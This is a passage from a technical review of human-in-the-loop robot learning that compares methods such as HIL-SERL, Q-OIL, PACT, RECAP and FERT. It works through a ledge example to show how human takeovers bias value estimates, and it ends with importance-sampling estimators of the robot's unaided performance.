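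The underlying algorithm comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023). They found that, with a few changes, an ordinary off-policy learner could use earlier data without a pretraining phase or an imitation term. One change was to draw half of each batch from the earlier data. Their earlier data were a fixed set, whereas HIL-SERL adds to this set during training, but only when a human takes over.

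### What half-and-half batches change

The mix of data in each batch changes how often the critic trains on each step. Suppose the RL buffer holds 10,000 steps, a tenth of them human-controlled, and the demonstrations add another 2,000. Human steps then make up 55 per cent of each batch, and a step from a takeover is 4.3 times as likely to enter a batch as one of the agent's own.

This is different from importance weighting, which would depend on how likely the agent policy was to choose the action. On the ledge at h = 0.9, importance weights would multiply each fast step by 0.6/0.06 = 10 and each slow step by 0.4/0.94 = 0.43, to restore the agent's own proportions. HIL-SERL's sampling moves the proportions the other way, because the demonstration buffer contains only slow steps:

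| Ledge steps | Share of fast | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60% | −0.2 |
| The log | 6% | 0.88 |
| HIL-SERL's batches | 3% | 0.94 |

Luo and colleagues credit their results partly to the off-policy algorithm, which they say weights human data by its relevance to the current policy. The loss has no such weight, so any selection happens indirectly, when the actor favours actions that the critic rates highly.

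In the ledge example, the proportions would not bias a tabular critic, since slow would still average 1 and fast −1. But they can bias even a tabular critic when luck affects the outcome, because the initial demonstrations are all successful attempts. Suppose an insertion works half the time for reasons that nobody can see. If the demonstration buffer holds only successful attempts, and the action is equally common in both buffers, the critic will estimate the insertion's chance of success as 0.75 instead of 0.5.

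### The comparison with imitation

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, in which a human also takes over when the policy does badly, but the policy then learns to copy the human's actions. Both methods had the same number of training episodes, and the operators aimed for a similar number of takeovers per episode. In 100 test trials per task, the HG-DAgger policies succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, and the HIL-SERL policies succeeded every time. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks.

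Two of the twelve tasks in the average are not part of the matched comparison. Takeovers are impractical when a robot is whipping a block out of a Jenga tower or flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation policies for these tasks trained on 50 and 200 plain demonstrations, respectively. Without these two tasks, the imitation average is 54.2 per cent, which still leaves a large gap.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of treating human steps as ordinary experience. HIL-SERL also learned from rewards and from the agent's own successes and failures, which imitation ignores. The human takeovers also differed because each policy made different mistakes. The result therefore shows that rewards and the agent's own experience help a great deal, but not whether human steps should be used unweighted to train the critic, because Luo and colleagues did not test a version that weighted those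 steps or left them out.

An ablation gives more direct evidence that the takeovers matter. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same algorithm succeeded in 48 per cent of memory-card insertions and none of the dashboard assemblies, though it still flipped the object every time. The takeovers were apparently essential in tasks where the robot had to keep adjusting its movements to what it saw.

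Later studies disagree on whether HIL-SERL beats imitation. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that HIL-SERL did better than HG-DAgger on three tasks, with success rates of 98, 36 and 16 per cent against 64, 26 and 12 per cent. *ReF-HIL* found that HG-DAgger did better on all five of its tasks, with success rates between 5 and 86.7 per cent, against 0 to 16.7 per cent for HIL-SERL.

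Training time probably explains much of this. The method introduced in *ReF-HIL* reached 90 per cent success within 18 to 63 minutes, so its experiments favour methods that learn quickly. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, ran HIL-SERL on a USB insertion task until it reached 100 per cent success, which took about 5 hours. The human does not have to be busy throughout training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, combined takeovers of this kind with a policy that chooses short sequences of actions. The combined method reached 100 per cent success in a simulated window installation, with 12 to 15 minutes of human supervision in three hours of training.

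### How a rescue inflates earlier values

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these lead the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training. This advice is hard to follow, since their own operators made long takeovers at first, and short ones were enough only once the policy had improved.

The warning is puzzling at first because the critic's target for the shortcut, 0.4 × Q(slow) + 0.6 × Q(fast), is −0.2 whatever the human does, as long as both estimates are correct.

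The inflation comes from Q(fast). The agent would go fast on 60 per cent of visits, but only 3 per cent of the ledge steps in a batch show the result, so the network has to estimate Q(fast) largely from steps that went slow. A robot arm's actions are continuous, so a bad action and its correction may differ by only a few millimetres, and a smooth function will tend to give them similar values. If the network did not distinguish the two actions at all, it would assign both the batch average of 0.94, and the shortcut would get that value too. A much smaller error would still make the agent wrongly choose the shortcut, because the shortcut's estimated value exceeds the detour's once the estimate for fast rises above 1/3.

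Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier steps, and the actor makes it worse by favoring actions that the critic overrates. An agent acting alone would try such an action and fail, and the failure would correct the critic's estimate. An attentive overseer prevents this correction by stepping in before the agent fails.

Ball and colleagues describe a severe form of this problem, in which the critic's estimates raise its own training targets and the values grow without limit. They prevent this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that no estimate can exceed the size of the last layer's weights, even for actions missing from the data. This stops the runaway growth but does not make the estimates accurate. Where a success is worth 1, an error of a few tenths can change which action looks best.

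Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report value overestimation in *GAINS* during real-robot training with human takeovers, where the robot kept returning to bad states after repeated corrections. They attribute the overestimation to the mismatch between human and agent actions, the many updates for each new step of data, approximation error, and the actor being trained to choose actions with high value estimates.

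Liu and colleagues measured the inflation on five real-robot tasks. For the stretches of poor agent actions in rescued episodes, they compared the critic's estimates with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the returns on every task, by 0.019 to 0.114. Those returns include the effect of the human's rescue, so the agent's unaided value was probably even lower. On the assembly task, the critic's estimates for the poor steps were 0.06 higher than the return from a successful rescue, yet the final policy succeeded in only 10 per cent of trials.

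However, inflated values do not always prevent learning. Wang and Wang train their critic directly on the logged returns, including the human contribution, so it estimates the value of the mixed policy and would value the shortcut at 0.88. They consider this an advantage and argue that HIL-SERL makes too little use of the returns from takeovers. At each state, their actor compares the current policy's action with a stored action and imitates the one with the higher estimated value. Their robot reached 99 per cent on the USB task in 30 minutes.

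This can work because the critic still ranks slow above fast, and its error about the shortcut disappears once the agent has learned to go slow. The inflation does lasting harm mainly when the agent cannot learn the human's recovery, because the agent then keeps entering situations that only the human can handle. Wang and Wang plan to test their critic against a bootstrapping one but report no results, so their method's speed may come from the actor rather than the critic.

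### Q-OIL's two critics

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats human-controlled steps as better than ordinary experience by adding a small bonus b to the reward of each one. The bonus draws the agent's exploration towards what people did. Because the corrections they recorded were often poor, the researchers wanted guidance that the agent could later stop following.

With a single critic, the bonus would flow back to the steps before the takeover and reward the mistakes that caused it. The bonus would also add up over a long takeover. If the critic comes to credit the agent's own actions with the bonus, a 30-step takeover at the main settings of b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99 could add as much as 0.65 to the value of the state where it began, compared with 1 for a success.

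Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

L_TD = E[(Q_TD(s,a) − (r + γ E_a'~π Q_TD(s',a')))²]

L_Opt = E[(Q_Opt(s,a) − (r + r_bonus + γ E_a'~π Q_TD(s',a')))²]

The bonus r_bonus equals b on human-controlled steps and 0 on all others. It is included in the training target for the optimistic critic Q_Opt but not in the target for the task critic Q_TD. Q_Opt's target uses Q_TD's estimate for the next state, so the bonus does not propagate to earlier steps. The actor maximises Q_Opt, with a small additional term that favours the human's actions.

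On the ledge, 540 of the 940 slow steps include the bonus b, so the Q_Opt value of the slow action is 1 + 0.57b. The shortcut's value stays at −0.2 because its target comes from Q_TD.

An ablation in simulation supports the design. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5. The success rate hardly changed with two critics but fell as the bonus grew with one. In a small grid world, a single critic spread the bonus over every visited state, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. That agent used simple Q-learning, so the bonus can spread this way even without approximation error.

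The second critic keeps the bonus from leaking, but it doesn't reduce the inflation that rescues themselves cause. Q_TD is the same kind of critic as HIL-SERL's and learns from the same lopsided data. Teegavarapu and colleagues call it an unbiased estimate of the true value. That would be true of a table with enough data on every action, but not of a network trained on few examples of what follows the agent's mistakes. They also acknowledge that approximation spreads the bonus to similar steps.

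On three real-robot tasks, Q-OIL nevertheless achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the methods it was compared with, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. There, they compared it with a combination of reinforcement learning and imitation of the human's steps, which is Q-OIL with b = 0.

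| Two-armed task | Success, Q-OIL | Success, comparison | Human control, Q-OIL | Human control, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bottle result rests on 30 test episodes and the coffee result on only 10, so the coffee figures could easily shift.

Q-OIL needs a record of who was in control but no model of the gate, which may depend on recent history. It relies on takeovers becoming rare, since the bonus is supposed to fade as human steps become a smaller share of the data. Takeovers were not yet rare at the end of the bottle task, when humans still controlled almost a fifth of the steps. The method also needs corrections to point in a useful direction more often than not.

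### Correcting credit within a rescued episode

PACT, the method of Liu and colleagues, finds the poor steps before a takeover with a progress model trained on 20 successful demonstrations. The model estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1, using the camera images and the arm's position. In each rescued episode, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It flags every step from that point until progress resumes, or until the takeover if it never does.

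For the flagged steps, PACT subtracts a correction from the critic's usual target y:

y_corr = y − ω(t) · max(Q(s_h, a_π) − Q(s_h, a_h), 0)

Here s_h is the state at the takeover, a_h is the human's first action, and a_π is an action drawn from the agent policy in the same state. The weight ω(t) rises from 0.05 at the start of the flagged stretch to 1 at its end, because the later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. A separate loss pulls the actor towards the human's action and away from the agent's.

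The correction is positive only when the critic ranks the agent's action above the human's at the takeover. If the network assigns both slow and fast a value of 0.94, the correction is zero and the shortcut stays overvalued. Liu and colleagues accept that their correction gives the direction of the adjustment but not its exact size.

PACT still made a clear difference in training. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90 per cent with the full method, 80 per cent without the actor's loss and 60 per cent without the critic's correction, so the critic's correction mattered more. PACT's estimates for the poor stretches were 0.042 to 0.152 below the returns the episodes earned. PACT may not be overcorrecting, because the agent alone would presumably have earned less than the rescued episodes did. Testing this would require letting the agent continue from those states without help.

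PACT makes stronger assumptions about the gate than Q-OIL does. It assumes that people take over after a visible loss of progress and that the human's first action is better than the agent's. A precautionary takeover, made before any progress is lost, therefore triggers no correction. The second assumption is also doubtful, because in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings the human's action had the higher estimated value in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

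### Using the rejected action only in the actor

OHP-RL, the method of Mo and colleagues, leaves the critic's update much as it is in HIL-SERL. During a takeover, the program stores both the human's action and the proposal it replaced. Only the executed action enters the critic, while the rejected proposal appears in an additional loss for the actor:

β(s) · (‖ã − a_h‖ − ‖ã − a_w‖)

Here ã is an action from the current policy, a_h is the human's action, and a_w is the policy's earlier proposal, which the human rejected. Minimising this loss moves the policy towards a_h and away from a_w.

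The weight β(s) sets the strength of this push in each state. Mo and colleagues call it a preference gate, but it is part of the training program and unrelated to the overseer's gate. The program trains β towards 0 in states where the agent was in control. In takeover states, it trains β towards σ(Q(s,a_h) − Q(s,ã)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The push should therefore weaken as the agent's action improves.

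This makes the push depend on the critic's accuracy. If rescues have inflated the estimate for the agent's action, β falls in the states where the agent still needs correcting. The effect of this error is limited because, when the critic's values lie between 0 and 1, the target for β in takeover states stays between about 0.27 and 0.73.

OHP-RL succeeded in 100 per cent of trials at pressing a bell, 70 per cent at pushing a ball and 68 per cent at moving a sandbag, compared with 98, 36 and 16 per cent for HIL-SERL. Success on the bell task fell to 76 per cent with β fixed at 0.5, and to 34 per cent without the reward-driven part of the actor's training. OHP-RL also coped fairly well with crude help. When the operators moved the arm to a safe region instead of towards the goal, its success on the sandbag task fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while that of a rival method that relies more on imitation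 fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

OHP-RL treats each takeover as a rejection of the action proposed at that moment. This suits an overseer who reacts to individual proposals. If people step in because the last few seconds went badly, the latest proposal may have been good, but the actor will still learn to avoid it.

### A reference value from human successes

*ReF-HIL* addresses a different problem, that the critic may undervalue the human's actions. It trains a separate set of values with implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates actions missing from its data. The successes in these data come from demonstrations and from the human-controlled ends of rescued episodes, so the agent's mistakes before a rescue get no credit in this training. The method also trains a reference policy on these successes, and uses its action a_ref as a stand-in for what a human would do.

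The main critic builds its estimates around that action:

Q(s,a) = B(s) + A(s,a) − A(s,a_ref)

B(s) is the value of the reference action, and the other two terms measure how much better or worse a is. One loss raises B(s) only when it is below the separately trained value. Another pushes the values of up to ten agent actions before each takeover below that of the reference action, by at least the value lost in one time step.

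This protects the last steps before a takeover, but not the earlier choices that led to them. For the next state, the critic's target uses either the agent's action or the reference action, whichever has the higher estimated value. On the ledge the reference action is slow, so the shortcut gets a value of 1, as in Q-learning, and the present agent's −0.2 is not used.

Operators can also mark a state as beyond recovery. The critic then learns the return for never succeeding from that state, which is the per-step penalty summed to the end of the time horizon. These marks provide information about failure that a log full of rescues lacks and that PACT, Q-OIL and OHP-RL do not collect.

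The ranking loss assumes that the agent's last actions before a takeover were worse than the human's would have been. At ten actions per second, it applies to the final second at most. Takeover timing may be too erratic for such a short window. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch the same failure videos repeatedly and mark when they would step in. One operator's timing varied by more than 3.3 seconds in 13 per cent of cases.

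Final success rates were between 91.7 and 100 per cent on the five tasks. Removing the reference values and the associated losses lowered success on the hardest task, routing two cables, from 95 to 46.7 per cent. The method also keeps the policy near human actions with a constraint that *ReF-HIL* calls a fence. Removing the fence lowered success on cable routing by 18.3 percentage points but raised it on gear assembly from 95 to 100 per cent, so the constraint can also reduce success.

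*ReF-HIL* also compares the critic's estimates with the recorded return along one successful cable-routing attempt. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.648 without the reference values and 0.136 with them. The larger error was mostly underestimation, because the reward for success had not yet propagated back to the early steps. Early in training, a critic can therefore underestimate a long but sound sequence of actions while overestimating mistakes that a human corrected. Lowering all of its estimates would make the underestimation worse.

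## Human-controlled steps as demonstrations

Imitation does not use a critic, so it avoids a critic's errors. The training program treats a correction as an example of what the agent should have done, and moves the policy towards the human's action in that state. It does not pass returns back to the steps before a takeover, so a successful rescue cannot reinforce the mistakes that led to it. However, the agent depends on the quality of the corrections and, in the simplest versions, learns nothing from outcomes.

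### Human-gated DAgger

The basic method, behaviour cloning, makes the recorded human actions as probable as possible under the policy:

maximise E[log π(a|s)]

An agent that learns only from complete demonstrations tends to drift. A small error takes it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the agent acts and an expert then labels every state it visited with the right action. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a 30-second task at 20 actions per second would need 600 such labels per attempt.

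In 2019, Kelly and colleagues replaced the labelling with takeovers in human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which did worse than HIL-SERL in Luo and colleagues' comparison. HG-DAgger adds the human-controlled steps to the training set and discards the agent's own. It assumes that whether the human is in control depends on the current state, and that everything the human does while in control is worth copying.

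At h = 0.9, a thousand visits to the ledge supply 540 human steps. All of them are slow, so a policy that copies them always goes slow there. But nobody takes over at the start, so the corrections don't show whether to choose the shortcut or the detour. Human-gated DAgger never overrates the shortcut, but it also doesn't learn the shortcut's value.

### Raising the weight of human steps

Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy retrained without the agent's steps may behave quite differently from the one the human was correcting, and so make new mistakes that no correction covers. Their intervention-weighted regression (2020) keeps the agent's steps so that the new policy stays close to the old one, and draws equal numbers of human and agent steps for each batch. A human step then counts N_agent/N_human times as much as an agent step, where N_agent and N_human are the numbers of steps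 the agent and the human contributed.

The case for favouring human steps depends on when people take control. Mandlekar and colleagues suppose that people take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, and hand back control once the robot is through. If so, a takeover marks where precision matters, and the human's actions demonstrate how to get past that point.

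They tested this in simulation, with one operator for a task of threading a rod through a ring and three operators for a coffee machine. These were the final success rates:

| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, without rebalancing | 74.7% | – |
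| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each figure comes from the best saved version of a policy, which somewhat overstates how well every method performs. Keeping the agent's steps without rebalancing worked no better than discarding them. The gain also came more from the training method than from better data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their method to the data collected with human-gated DAgger, it still reached 87.3 and 85.6 per cent.

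However, copying the agent's steps also copies the mistakes that made the human intervene. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system that gives no weight to the agent's last 15 steps before each takeover. Corrections get half of the total weight, full demonstrations are weighted by their share of the dataset, and the agent's other steps get the rest. Fifteen steps took about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

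Sirius gives zero weight to the two seconds before a takeover, which assumes that the human was reacting late to bad actions in that period. This is a stronger assumption about the gate than in the same paper's formula, where a takeover depends only on the current state. If the human took over as a precaution, Sirius discards good steps.

Sirius improved on the best earlier methods by 8 per cent on two simulated tasks and 27 per cent on two real-robot tasks. Success peaked when corrections had half the weight, and removing the special treatment of any class of steps made the policy worse. When the researchers capped the memory at 500 trajectories and discarded those with the least human control first, the policy did at least as well as with the full data. However, only one person operated the robot in each task, so the two-second window and the half weighting for corrections may not suit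 other operators.

Implicit Q-learning did worse on the same data, even with extra rewards for human steps and penalties for the steps before a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues note that every trajectory in their data ends in success, because the human always rescued the robot. With a reliable overseer, the data contain few failures for training a value function, which is a good reason to use imitation instead if the overseer is also skilled.

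### Trust weights are not importance weights

Sirius computes the weight of a step from its class c, for example "correction" or "agent step just before a takeover":

w = P*(c)/P(c)

P(c) is the share of that class in the data, and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues justify this ratio by importance sampling, and the ratio does correctly convert one mix of classes into another. But the designers set the target mix by how far they trust each class, not by what the agent would produce alone. To recover the agent's own mix, they would need the importance weight π(a|s)/b(a|s), where b is the mixed behaviour policy.

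The ledge log makes the difference concrete. Suppose that h = 0.9, there are no separate demonstrations and all of a thousand trips take the shortcut. The log then holds 2,000 steps, one at the start and one on the ledge for each trip. If each set of weights averages 1, a single step gets:

| Step in the log | Number | Human-gated DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius | Importance weight |
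|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, takeover follows | 540 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut, no takeover | 460 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Slow, by the human | 540 | 3.70 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.43 |
| Slow, by the agent | 400 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| Fast, by the agent | 60 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 10 |

An importance weight does not depend on who chose the action, so all slow steps get the same weight. Fast steps get by far the most weight because the overseer removed most of them. The weights in the other three columns are higher for the human's steps and keep fast steps rare. The weighted average return on the ledge is 1 for human-gated DAgger, 0.94 for intervention-weighted regression and 0.91 for Sirius. With importance weights it is −0.2, which is the agent's unaided value.

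The imitation methods aren't designed to estimate that value, so the gap isn't a flaw in them. It becomes a problem only if someone takes the reweighted data to show how the agent behaves alone.

Unlike the two older methods, Sirius discourages choices that lead to takeovers. If the agent had taken each route 1,000 times, 460 shortcut choices would keep their weight against 1,000 detour choices, so the copied policy would take the shortcut on 32 per cent of trips instead of 50. This helps while the agent is reckless on the ledge. Once it reliably goes slow, the takeovers and the discouragement stop, but nothing in the method pushes the agent back towards the shortcut, which is by then the better route.

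### RECAP adds outcomes to imitation

Trust weights still ignore how well each attempt went. RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced in November 2025 at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, brings in outcomes but still trains the policy by imitation. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One round of training has five steps:

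1. The robot attempts the task many times and people mark each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. The program fits a value function V to the observed returns of all the data so far, including the human-controlled steps. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra amount, so in a successful episode the return is minus the number of steps left.
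3. For each recorded action, the program computes the advantage, which measures how much better things went than V predicted. It adds up the rewards over the next 50 steps and the value at the end of them, then subtracts the value at the beginning.
4. The action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and a negative one otherwise. The threshold usually makes about 40 per cent of the new robot data positive. Every human correction gets a positive label, whatever its advantage.
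5. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, it receives the positive label.

The label serves the same purpose as the weights in Sirius. The policy associates poor actions with the negative label, so it can learn from them without repeating them. When conditioned on the positive label, it approximates the mixed behaviour policy restricted to actions with that label.

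The value function has no correction for takeovers. Amin and colleagues describe it as the value of the policy that the dataset represents, which is a mixture of human behaviour and earlier robot policies. On the ledge at h = 0.9, that value is 0.88, so the advantage of slow is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 and the advantage of fast is −1 − 0.88 = −1.88. With a threshold of zero, slow gets the positive label and fast gets the negative one, so the policy learns to go slow even without the forced label.

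The choice of route is less straightforward. If the log contains both routes equally often, the value at the start is halfway between 0.88 and 0.6, or 0.74. The shortcut then has an advantage of 0.14 and the detour one of −0.14, so the new policy takes the shortcut. The old policy would do badly there, averaging −0.2 without the human's help. But the same round of training also changes how the agent acts on the ledge. If the new policy goes slow with probability p, the shortcut returns 2p − 1 on average, which beats the detour only when p is above 0.8. RECAP's error about the route therefore lowers the agent's return unless the agent masters the human's recovery in the same round.

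Episodes without a human reduce the error. For each round of its box-assembly task, RECAP used 600 autonomous trials and 360 with interventions. If the ledge data had the same mix, ignoring demonstrations, the fitted value would be 0.625 × (−0.2) + 0.375 × 0.88, or about 0.2, and the detour would get the positive label. RECAP makes no explicit assumption about when experts take over, but its values still depend on their habits and on how many episodes they supervise.

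Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training only on demonstrations for the task. Success reached 90 per cent or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping. Two rounds of training doubled the rate of successful box assembly.

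It is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues did not test RECAP without the forced positive label. On a simpler laundry task with T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and the rate of successful folds still rose by 50 per cent over two rounds. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In the main text they attribute this to reinforcement learning without intervention data, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

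Amin and colleagues justify the forced label by assuming that experts always provide good corrections. But they doubt this assumption, because a takeover disrupts the robot's work and even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle aspects of behavior such as speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone.

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, combined RECAP's label with more frequent sampling of high-advantage steps, and came first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a garment-folding competition. The system uses both kinds of weight. Its action training deliberately favours good steps, but the parts of the network that predict success need unbiased data. For those parts, the program weights each step by the inverse of its sampling probability, which it knows because it set the probabilities itself.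 This cancels the program's own selection but not any selection by a human overseer. Larchenko also found that corrections didn't help much in simulation, though there were too few controlled tests to show why.

### Letting a critic judge the human

Forcing a positive label on a human correction teaches the agent to copy every hesitation in it. *ROVE*, published in June 2026, argues that this is a serious problem for humanoid robots with dexterous hands. The operator wears a headset and controls the robot with their own body movements, but must match its posture before taking over. Even skilled operators then pause, pull a hand back, or keep working from a position close to failure.

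*ROVE* therefore divides an episode with a takeover into three stages: the agent's own attempt, the operator's adaptation to the robot, and the recovery. Adaptation ends when the operator begins to make steady progress, and the episode then receives a penalty of 500 in addition to the usual penalty of 1 per step. This lowers the returns of the steps before it, both the agent's mistakes and the operator's fumbling, but not those of the recovery.

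The penalty in *ROVE*, like the override penalty that Krasowski and colleagues tested, reduces the credit that a rescue gives to earlier choices. The right size for either penalty can't be determined from the log, and *ROVE* sets its own by hand.

*ROVE* then fits an optimistic critic. Let δ be the bootstrapped target minus the current estimate. The loss is τδ² when δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² when it is negative. At τ = 0.5 the critic learns the average outcome, and as τ approaches 1 it moves towards the best outcomes in the data. This suits data in which many attempts at the same recovery are clumsy, because the average would set too low a standard. The critic also trains on videos of people doing the task, which show recoveries that are rare in robot data. A threshold on the resulting advantages sets the labels, so the policy no longer treats every human action as good.

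Optimism moves the estimate further from the unaided value. Without the takeover penalty, τ = 0.9 would raise the ledge's value from 0.88 to 0.99. Even if the log contained only the agent's steps, the ledge's value would be 0.71 instead of −0.2, which is above the detour's 0.6.

On two real tasks, human-gated DAgger did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often moved hesitantly. Over three rounds of *ROVE*, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* had a higher average success rate than RECAP, but the two methods differ in both the critic and the labelling of human segments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging corrections. It does suggest that copying takeovers indiscriminately can do harm when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* assumes that takeovers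 happen near failure and that operators start to act usefully after a while, which requires less skill from them than RECAP does.

### The comparison on up to 96 robots

In October 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues published the largest comparison of these approaches, *Learning from Fleet Experience*. They trained two-armed robots on five tasks, first on demonstrations and then with human-gated DAgger across several robots. RECAP and their own method, FERT, both started from the resulting policy for each task. Each figure below comes from 120 trials. The trained policies were tested on two robots that had supplied no training data.

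| Task | Demonstrations | Human-gated DAgger | RECAP | FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
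| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

FERT uses no human corrections after the starting policy. The robots work without takeovers, operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy imitates the successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, finds similar moments in successful attempts and trains on those more often. On phone packing with 16 robots, success fell from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent without this search. Because nobody takes over, the logged success rate directly measures the agent's unaided performance.

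The comparison with RECAP is uneven. Yu and colleagues gave RECAP a single round of training, starting from a policy that had never learned to use the advantage label. For phone packing, it had 458 new trajectories on top of the 978 from human-gated DAgger, while FERT's 96-robot run on the same task collected 9,834 episodes. FERT used 16 or 32 robots on the other tasks. With only eight robots, FERT reached 70.8 per cent on phone packing, which was lower than its starting policy. FERT's advantage therefore depends on having many robots, and the experiment doesn't show that it learns more from each episode.

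The study also shows how much imitation depends on the people and robots involved. The team's version of human-gated DAgger dropped the first moments of each takeover to avoid copying hesitation, but with corrections from a single robot, it still lowered success at stool assembly from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Using more robots helped at first, but going from eight to 16 lowered success on the stool from 80 to 63.3 per cent, possibly because the operators could not monitor so many robots well.

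The human operators' success rates varied widely too. At phone packing, one of the six succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, while two succeeded in 95 per cent. Averaged across the five tasks, human-gated DAgger succeeded in 81.0 per cent of attempts and the operators in 80.7 per cent. This fits the idea that copying corrections brings an agent to about its overseers' level, and that going further requires learning from which attempts succeed.

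## Weighting steps by their probability

Importance weighting is meant to estimate the agent's unaided performance from a log that contains human takeovers. It treats the bias from takeovers as a mismatch between the agent's probability distribution and the log's. The idea is old and mathematically exact, but robot teams seldom use it. Mo and colleagues observe that systems like HIL-SERL still use human takeovers mainly as replay data. Evidence on the method comes mostly from statistics, clinical trials and, lately, language models.

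### The importance-sampling identity

Suppose action a in state s brings an average return G(a). The agent's expected return is a sum over its possible actions, and multiplying and dividing each term by b(a|s) leaves the sum unchanged:

E_π[G] = Σ_a π(a|s) G(a) = Σ_a b(a|s) · (π(a|s)/b(a|s)) · G(a) = E_b[w·G]

The average return over the agent's own actions equals the average over the logged actions when each logged return is multiplied by the importance weight w = π(a|s)/b(a|s). This requires overlap, meaning that every action the agent may take must have some chance of appearing in the log, because otherwise its weight is undefined.

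With the ledge's weights at h = 0.9, which are 0.43 for slow and 10 for fast, a thousand visits give

(940 × 0.43 × 1 + 60 × 10 × (−1)) / 1,000 = (400 − 600) / 1,000 = −0.2

which is the unaided value. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs of the same size. A single log can still mislead. The number of fast steps varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, and each additional one lowers the estimate by 0.01. A log with 50 fast steps gives −0.10, and one with 70 gives −0.30.

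### From one step to a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The environment's probabilities are the same whoever acts, so they cancel when one divides the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under b:

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)

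The analyst therefore needs no model of the environment. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, compared several estimators built on this product. With n trajectories, returns R_i and weights w_i, the main forms are:

- Trajectory: (1/n) Σ_i w_i R_i
- Per-decision: (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t r_t Π_(k≤t) π(a_k|s_k)/b(a_k|s_k)
- Self-normalised: Σ_i w_i R_i / Σ_i w_i

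The per-decision form weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot have affected it. Like the trajectory form, it is unbiased. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. It is biased in a finite log but converges to the right value, and is often more stable because a huge weight also enlarges the denominator. For the ledge logs with 50 and 70 fast steps, the self-normalised form gives −0.11 and −0.28, slightly closer to the truth.

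The problem with all three is the size of the weights. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. *Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) uses it to compare estimators. In a large log, it comes to n divided by the mean squared weight. On the ledge, the mean squared weight is 0.94 × 0.43² + 0.06 × 10² = 6.17, so a thousand visits are about as informative as 162 equally weighted ones.

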